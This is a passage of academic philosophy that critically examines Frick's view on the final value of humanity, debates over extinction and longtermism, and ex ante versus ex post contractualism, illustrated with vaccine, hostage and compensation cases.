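### How much humanity's value weighs

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects to any view that counts a further value besides the welfare of future people. These include Frick's view and the view that extinction would be bad because it would make the sacrifices of past generations pointless. He admits that such views are initially more attractive than the one he prefers, on which the value of humanity's future is just the total welfare in it. But he thinks their defenders cannot say how much the further value is worth.

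Fanciullo compares extinction with two possible futures. In the first, every life is barely worth living, and he expects everyone to prefer it to extinction. In the second, every life is barely *not* worth living, and he expects even people who believe in humanity's final value to prefer extinction. The first future can be turned into the second by changing one life at a time. If only total welfare matters, extinction becomes the better outcome as soon as the bad lives outweigh the good ones. If humanity also has final value, extinction should become better only after more lives have changed.

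Fanciullo asks how much later extinction becomes better. If it does so after one more life has changed, humanity's final value is worth no more than the difference between a slightly good life and a slightly bad one. If it does so much later, any particular point seems arbitrary. One could call some of these futures incommensurate with extinction, but would then have to say where the incommensurability stops and extinction becomes better.

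This does not seem a strong reason to give up final value. It is wrong to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if keeping it would take ten extra minutes, and permissible if keeping it would mean losing a leg. Nobody can say exactly where in between it becomes permissible, but nobody concludes that promises have no weight. Fanciullo's own view also depends on comparisons of this kind, because judging that a life is barely worth living requires weighing its pains against its friendships and achievements. He accepts that there may be a right answer we cannot identify and that he has not shown views like Frick's to be false, but he thinks the difficulty should make us suspicious of them.

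Frick faces a harder version of the problem. Fanciullo lets the good lives in a mixed future make up for the bad ones. On Frick's view, the happiness of the good lives is no reason to create them, so it cannot offset the misery of the bad ones. Any long future will contain some wretched lives, and a longer one will contain more. Frick does not have to add up all this misery, since he argues in his dissertation that a small risk of a wretched life can be justifiable to the person who bears it. But humanity's final value still has to count for a good deal, and neither of his premises establishes how much it counts for.

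### Unfinished business

Several philosophers have compared the early extinction of humanity to the death of a young person. Jonathan Bennett thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, partly because some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished, though he regarded this as a personal preference. Kavka and Michael Tooley held similar views. Frick sides with Lenman against them. A human life has a natural shape that human history lacks, and humanity's childhood is just whatever happened early on. Frick says that humanity is "not a super-individual". It has no interests of its own, and its only projects are those of its members.

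Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, develops Bennett's idea in a way that largely avoids this criticism. His main example is science, which has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, towards which each generation can make progress. (He thinks art has no comparable goal.) Reaching this goal or getting closer to it would be valuable, and extinction any time soon would prevent that. He compares science to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. A runner can want her team to win without believing that the team has a moral status beyond that of its members. Similarly, one can want people to finish what earlier people began without thinking of humanity as a person with a project.

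Knutzen thinks we should make sure that institutions are just *if* the human story continues, but that this gives us no reason to continue it. Frick agrees about justice. But Knutzen treats scientific understanding differently, as something worth bringing about even if it makes nobody better off. He thinks it would make humanity's future more meaningful, and that this can matter apart from welfare.

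Knutzen's view and Frick's can therefore favour different futures. Knutzen imagines a choice between a long future with little cultural development and a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full cultural potential. His account favours the shorter future, while Frick's concern for survival favours the longer one, although Frick's remark about flourishing complicates this if a stagnant humanity would not be flourishing. Knutzen also accepts that if people had completed all their valuable shared projects, his account would give them no reason to avoid extinction, whereas Frick's reason would still apply. Since Knutzen offers unfinished business as only part of what would make extinction bad, Frick could accept it as an additional reason. It would matter most while there was still a great deal left to find out.

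## What follows for extinction risk and for imposing risk on others

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Much of the case for it rests on multiplying a small probability by a very large number of lives. On an estimate that Greaves calls conservative, ten thousand trillion people could live in the future. A research programme that lowered the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then add a hundred million lives in expectation, which looks better than saving ten million people alive today.

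Frick's view rules out this calculation, because the happiness of those hundred million people is no reason to bring them into existence. That leaves the effect on the roughly eight billion people already alive. If extinction would kill them all, the same programme would save an expected eighty. Frick can add humanity's final value, but if he reasons in terms of expected value, he has to multiply it by the same tiny probability. For the programme to matter as much as longtermists think, humanity's final value would have to equal that of about ten thousand trillion lives, and he gives no reason to think it does.

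Frick's view makes less difference when the risks are large. A programme that lowered the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one percentage point would save an expected eighty million living people, which is reason enough to pay for it. Humanity's final value matters more for threats that would harm few people now alive, such as an asteroid due in three thousand years or a slow fall in birth rates.

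In his dissertation, Frick calls the reason to keep humanity going "weighty", but he doesn't say what it outweighs. He sees no value in a larger population beyond what survival and flourishing need. On his view, settling other planets would be worthwhile if it made humanity harder to wipe out, but not because trillions more people could then live. It is less clear whether a longer future gives us more reason to keep humanity going. Frick wants humanity to survive for as long as possible, and if a future twice as long gave us twice the reason, longtermists could repeat their calculation with years in place of lives. But cherishing something does not seem to work like this. Someone who restores a painting wants it to last, but she would hardly think the job ten thousand times as important if the painting could last ten thousand times as long.

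Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, places Frick with Cohen among philosophers who want to conserve a valuable thing that already exists, while others want there to be more flourishing lives. Mogensen points out that this disagreement affects what counts as survival. People who want to conserve humanity will naturally look for descendants who resemble us in mind and body, and may not count radically alien ones. People who care mainly about whether good values govern the future could welcome alien descendants, provided they became alien for the right reasons.

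Survival could also be bad for other animals. Mogensen cites Todd May, who thinks humans inflict so much torment on animals that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. Frick sets this possibility aside. But if the Procreation Asymmetry applies to animals, the possibility is a bigger problem for him than for a total utilitarian, because the happiness of some future animals could not make up for the misery of others.

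### Whether the reason would run out

Humanity cannot last forever, since the stars will go out. Handfield, in *A good exit*, therefore compares extinction sooner with extinction later. He thinks the strongest reasons for delay belong to the last few generations, whose projects and attachments extinction would cut short. Some generation has to suffer this, but delay benefits the generation that would otherwise have been the last. The people who become the last generation instead would not otherwise have existed, so reasons of this kind always favour delay.

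Handfield also considers impartial reasons, and expects these to favour ending the species eventually. The longer humanity exists, the more likely it is to face conditions in which it would be better to have no more descendants. People living then would have a possibly tragic conflict between their own attachments and an impartial duty to let humanity end.

Frick can accept much of this, since he thinks the reason to sustain humanity gives way if future lives would not be worth living. Whether a bleak period in the distant future counts against sustaining humanity now depends on what people will do during it. If they would stop having children, few miserable lives would follow. But if their attachments would lead them to keep having children, we can foresee those miserable lives, and we are like a couple who know they will neglect their child. We could not then count the happiness of the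 generations in between against this misery, so humanity's final value would have to outweigh it.

### Whether extinction would be a worse outcome

Frick's defence of neutrality about happy lives creates another difficulty. Consider three outcomes:

1. Everyone dies next year.
2. Everyone now alive has a long, happy life, but nobody has any more children.
3. Everyone now alive has the same long, happy life, and humanity continues.

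There are three outcomes to compare: everyone dies next year, everyone lives on but has no descendants, or everyone lives on and has descendants. The second is clearly better than the first. If adding happy people is neutral, the third is incommensurate with the second. But Frick accepts that a neutral addition can cancel out a harm, so the third may also be incommensurate with the first. In that case, it would not be worse for everyone to die next year than for everyone to live on and have descendants, which is very hard to believe.

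Humanity's final value could solve the problem by making the third outcome better than the second, and therefore better than the first, but only if that value is large enough. A small amount might leave the second and third outcomes incommensurate, just as the painter's slight extra accomplishment did not make him a better artist than the musician.

Frick could instead appeal to people's reasons. The claims of the living and the value of humanity both count in favour of the third outcome over the first, and nothing counts against it except whatever misery the future would contain. These reasons are enough to conclude that we should prevent the disaster, even if we cannot rank the outcomes. But they don't settle how much a government should spend on preventing it, because calculating expected value requires outcomes that can be compared.

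### The mass vaccination cases

Preventing a disaster often means exposing people to some risk, and Frick asks when this is justifiable to them. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) starts from contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, and their objections cannot be added together. Scanlon imagines a worker in a television station who is suffering painful electric shocks and can be rescued only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. However many millions are watching, no viewer has a complaint as strong as his, so the broadcast must stop.

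Contractualists disagree about how to measure complaints when nobody knows who will suffer. Ex post contractualists look at the outcomes people end up with, whereas ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects beforehand. Frick defends the ex ante approach with examples in which a virus will kill one million children unless they receive a vaccine.

| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
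|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed, and otherwise dies | A 0.1 per cent risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 known children die | Certain death | Death |

We can expect about a thousand children to die with Vaccine 2, and at least one almost certainly will. An ex post contractualist therefore prefers Vaccine 1, since a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 because he discounts each child's complaint against dying by the probability of death, which makes it weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis. But he prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, because the thousand known children are certain to die with Vaccine 3, so their complaints keep their full strength.

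Frick argues for this by considering one child at a time. Rüger (2018) illustrates the argument with his own numbers in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would give her Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, and treating one does not take anything from another. Afterwards we could tell the parents of any child who died that we had done what was best for their child, given what we knew, without having to say that the benefits to other children outweighed the death.

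### Known victims and separate acts

Frick thinks it matters whether we know only that *someone* will die or know that a *particular* person will. But he does not require us to find out at any price. If only a very expensive test could identify the children a vaccine would fail to help, he thinks we could justify giving the vaccine without the test. Each child would still be very likely to benefit, and there are limits to what we must spend to learn more about each case.

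This seems to permit some terrible policies. Suppose doctors could choose a few people at random and perform harmful experiments on them, and the resulting cures would improve everyone's prospects. Beforehand, everyone would have reason to favour the plan. Frick rules it out with his Decomposition Test, which requires each act in a plan to be justifiable to each person when it is performed. The random selection may pass, but the experiments do not, since by then the doctors would be imposing severe harm on known people.

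Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, applies the test to a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, where only one pilot in four survived his missions. The commanders could have drawn lots and sent half the pilots out with more bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed behind. This would have raised each pilot's chance of survival to one in two, but after the draw the commanders would have had to order particular men to fly to certain death. The plan passes the test if we consider only the draw, but fails if we also consider the orders.

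Frick accepts that his approach sometimes gives too much weight to a known victim. In one example, we can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on safety measures that would reduce a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety measures would save two lives in expectation, but Frick thinks we should rescue Jones, since no other miner has a complaint nearly as strong. With a thousand other miners, the expected number of lives saved rises to twenty, although no individual's complaint is any stronger. Frick agrees that with enough expected deaths we should let Jones die. To explain this, he adds a concern for people's well-being in general that lies outside contractualism.

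Rüger finds this addition ad hoc and points out that ex post contractualists could rescue their own theory in the same way. When choosing between the first two vaccines, they could say that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss to accept to save a thousand children. His objection seems fair, so Frick's case against them must depend on his argument about the single child.

### Objections from ignorance

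Rüger's main objection concerns a villain who has put twenty-six hostages in separate glass boxes. We must choose between letting him shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, and letting him shoot at the other twenty-five, which are made of stronger glass. Those boxes would stop the bullets, but the hostages inside would be permanently disfigured, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires us to save her, since nobody else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which box. Shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 9.62, compared with 9.52 if the villain shoots at the others. Frick's theory therefore seems to require us to let the person in the weak box die.

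Rüger cannot see why painting over the glass should make it permissible to choose the weak box. If there had been only a few hostages, saving the person in the weak box would have been in everyone's interest, so the decision depends on how many people would escape a fairly minor injury. He thinks this is just the kind of aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid. Frick could reply that the number matters only because it changes each person's own chances, and that every hostage would want us to choose the weak box if she didn't know which box was hers. This is true, but someone is already in that box, and she would want us to choose it only because she didn't know she was in it.

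Steuwer agrees with Rüger that we should not ignore this person merely because we cannot identify her. Contractualism is about what we could justify to people, and he sees no reason why our ignorance should affect that. He compares the case to a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients with different diseases, without knowing which patient has which. The doctor could say that the treatment offers both patients the same prospects, but she knows it will help one at the other's expense.

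Even so, Steuwer does not adopt the ex post approach. Suppose polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical would prevent this but give each of them an independent one-in-forty-million chance of dying. Among forty million people, someone will quite probably die, so an ex post contractualist may forbid the state to use the chemical. But the same contractualist may permit a county of 450,000 people to use it, because the chance that anyone there will die is only about 1 per cent. If every county used it, each Californian would face the same risk that the state was forbidden to impose.

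Steuwer proposes discounting complaints only when the outcome is still open. If a vaccine kills one person in a million through a random mutation, nobody is doomed in advance, and we may discount the complaint. If it kills people with an undetectable gene, their fate is already settled and their complaints have full strength. This deals with the glass boxes, but a parent who hears that a vaccine carries a one-in-a-million risk has no obvious reason to ask whether the cause is a mutation or a gene. Steuwer replies that consent given only out of ignorance carries no moral weight. But nearly all medical decisions involve ignorance of this sort, and his view could rule out many vaccines that informed parents would choose.

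In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen proposes a compromise that counts both the harms people eventually suffer and the risks they have to live with. This gives the person in the weak box a complaint based on more than her prospects, although a defender of this view also has to specify how much each consideration counts.

### Compensation

The argument about the single child works only when a risky policy is in everyone's interest before the outcome is known. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who bear a risk and get nothing in return. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths as he does, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of this kind of injury. Endörfer argues that if Jeb's complaint against air travel is only a complaint against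 this tiny risk, then ex ante contractualism can explain only why he should receive a tiny payment. He calls this the callousness objection.

One possible reply uses Frick's Decomposition Test. Once Jeb is injured, refusing to help him is a separate act, and it must be justifiable to a man who we know has lost an arm. But this gives him the same claim as a farmer injured by lightning, so it does not explain why people who fly, in particular, should pay.

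A better reply is to compare two rules that both permit flying, one with full compensation and one with none. We should expect ten injuries, so if a hundred million people fly, each passenger's share of the cost is one ten-millionth of a full payment. Without compensation, each person under a flight path would lose an expected one-millionth of a payment. Their complaints against having no compensation are therefore stronger than the passengers' complaints against paying, even when discounted for the improbability of injury. With fewer than ten million passengers, the passengers' complaints would be stronger, unless the money did more good for an injured farmer than for a passenger, as it probably would. Ex ante contractualists can therefore require full compensation in many cases, though it is odd that what Jeb is owed should depend on how many people fly.

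### Having children

In his dissertation, Frick applies his account of risk to procreation. Every couple who have a child run a small risk that the child will have a condition so terrible that its life is not worth living. For some of these conditions, a child who has the condition could not have existed without it. One cannot tell such a child that it had a good chance of a better life, because the good chance was that someone else would exist instead.

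Frick answers that this matters less than it seems to. If a bystander gains nothing from a risky activity, it affects her only if things go wrong, and her good chance of escaping harm is not a benefit of the activity. Yet we may sometimes expose bystanders to small risks. Frick therefore discounts the child's complaint heavily, because the probability that this child will exist and suffer is tiny, and compares it with the certain burden on would-be parents of never being allowed to have children.

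The discount seems too large. Suppose that *any* child a couple had would be miserable. Which child they have depends on when they conceive, and there are so many possibilities that any particular child is very unlikely to exist and suffer. If each possible child's complaint is discounted accordingly, it is permissible for the couple to have a child who is certain to be miserable, which Frick's own Procreation Asymmetry rules out. He should instead ask how likely it is that *whichever* child they have will be miserable. But that combines the complaints of different possible people into one, and Frick objects when ex post contractualists do the same with whoever turns out to be a victim.

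### Extinction and individual complaints

Frick applied the theory to having children, but not to extinction. In 2017, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four objections a contractualist might raise to extinction: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, people now alive would suffer pain or death, and they would suffer psychological trauma. She concluded that contractualists can accept only the last two, because only these give existing people complaints of their own. If everyone freely chose to have no more children and nobody suffered as a result, it is hard to see whom they would have wronged.

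In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue, against both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people may have claims to exist. Frick cannot accept this, because such claims would give us a reason to create happy people, and he denies that we have one. But he can agree with Finneron-Burns that extinction need not wrong anyone and still think there is a moral reason to prevent it. That reason comes from humanity's own value, and humanity is not a person who could reject a principle. Scanlon intended contractualism to cover only what people owe to each other, so it leaves room for such a reason.

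In one of Steuwer's examples, releasing a gas carries a one-in-forty-million chance of killing every Californian at once. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same if there were forty million separate guns, one aimed at each Californian, and each gun had that chance of firing. If we extend both cases to the whole world, each person's ex ante complaint is still the same, but the gas could end humanity, whereas the guns would almost certainly leave nearly everyone alive. An appeal to individual complaints leaves out this difference, but Frick can say that humanity's final value gives us an additional reason not to release the gas.

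It is harder to say what should happen when our reason to preserve humanity conflicts with people's complaints. Suppose birth rates fell so far that humanity would die out unless governments forced women to have children. Each woman would have a very strong complaint against being forced, and nobody would have a comparable complaint against letting humanity die out. Frick could agree that forcing them would be wrong, and say that humanity's value gives us reason to make it easier for people who want children to have them.
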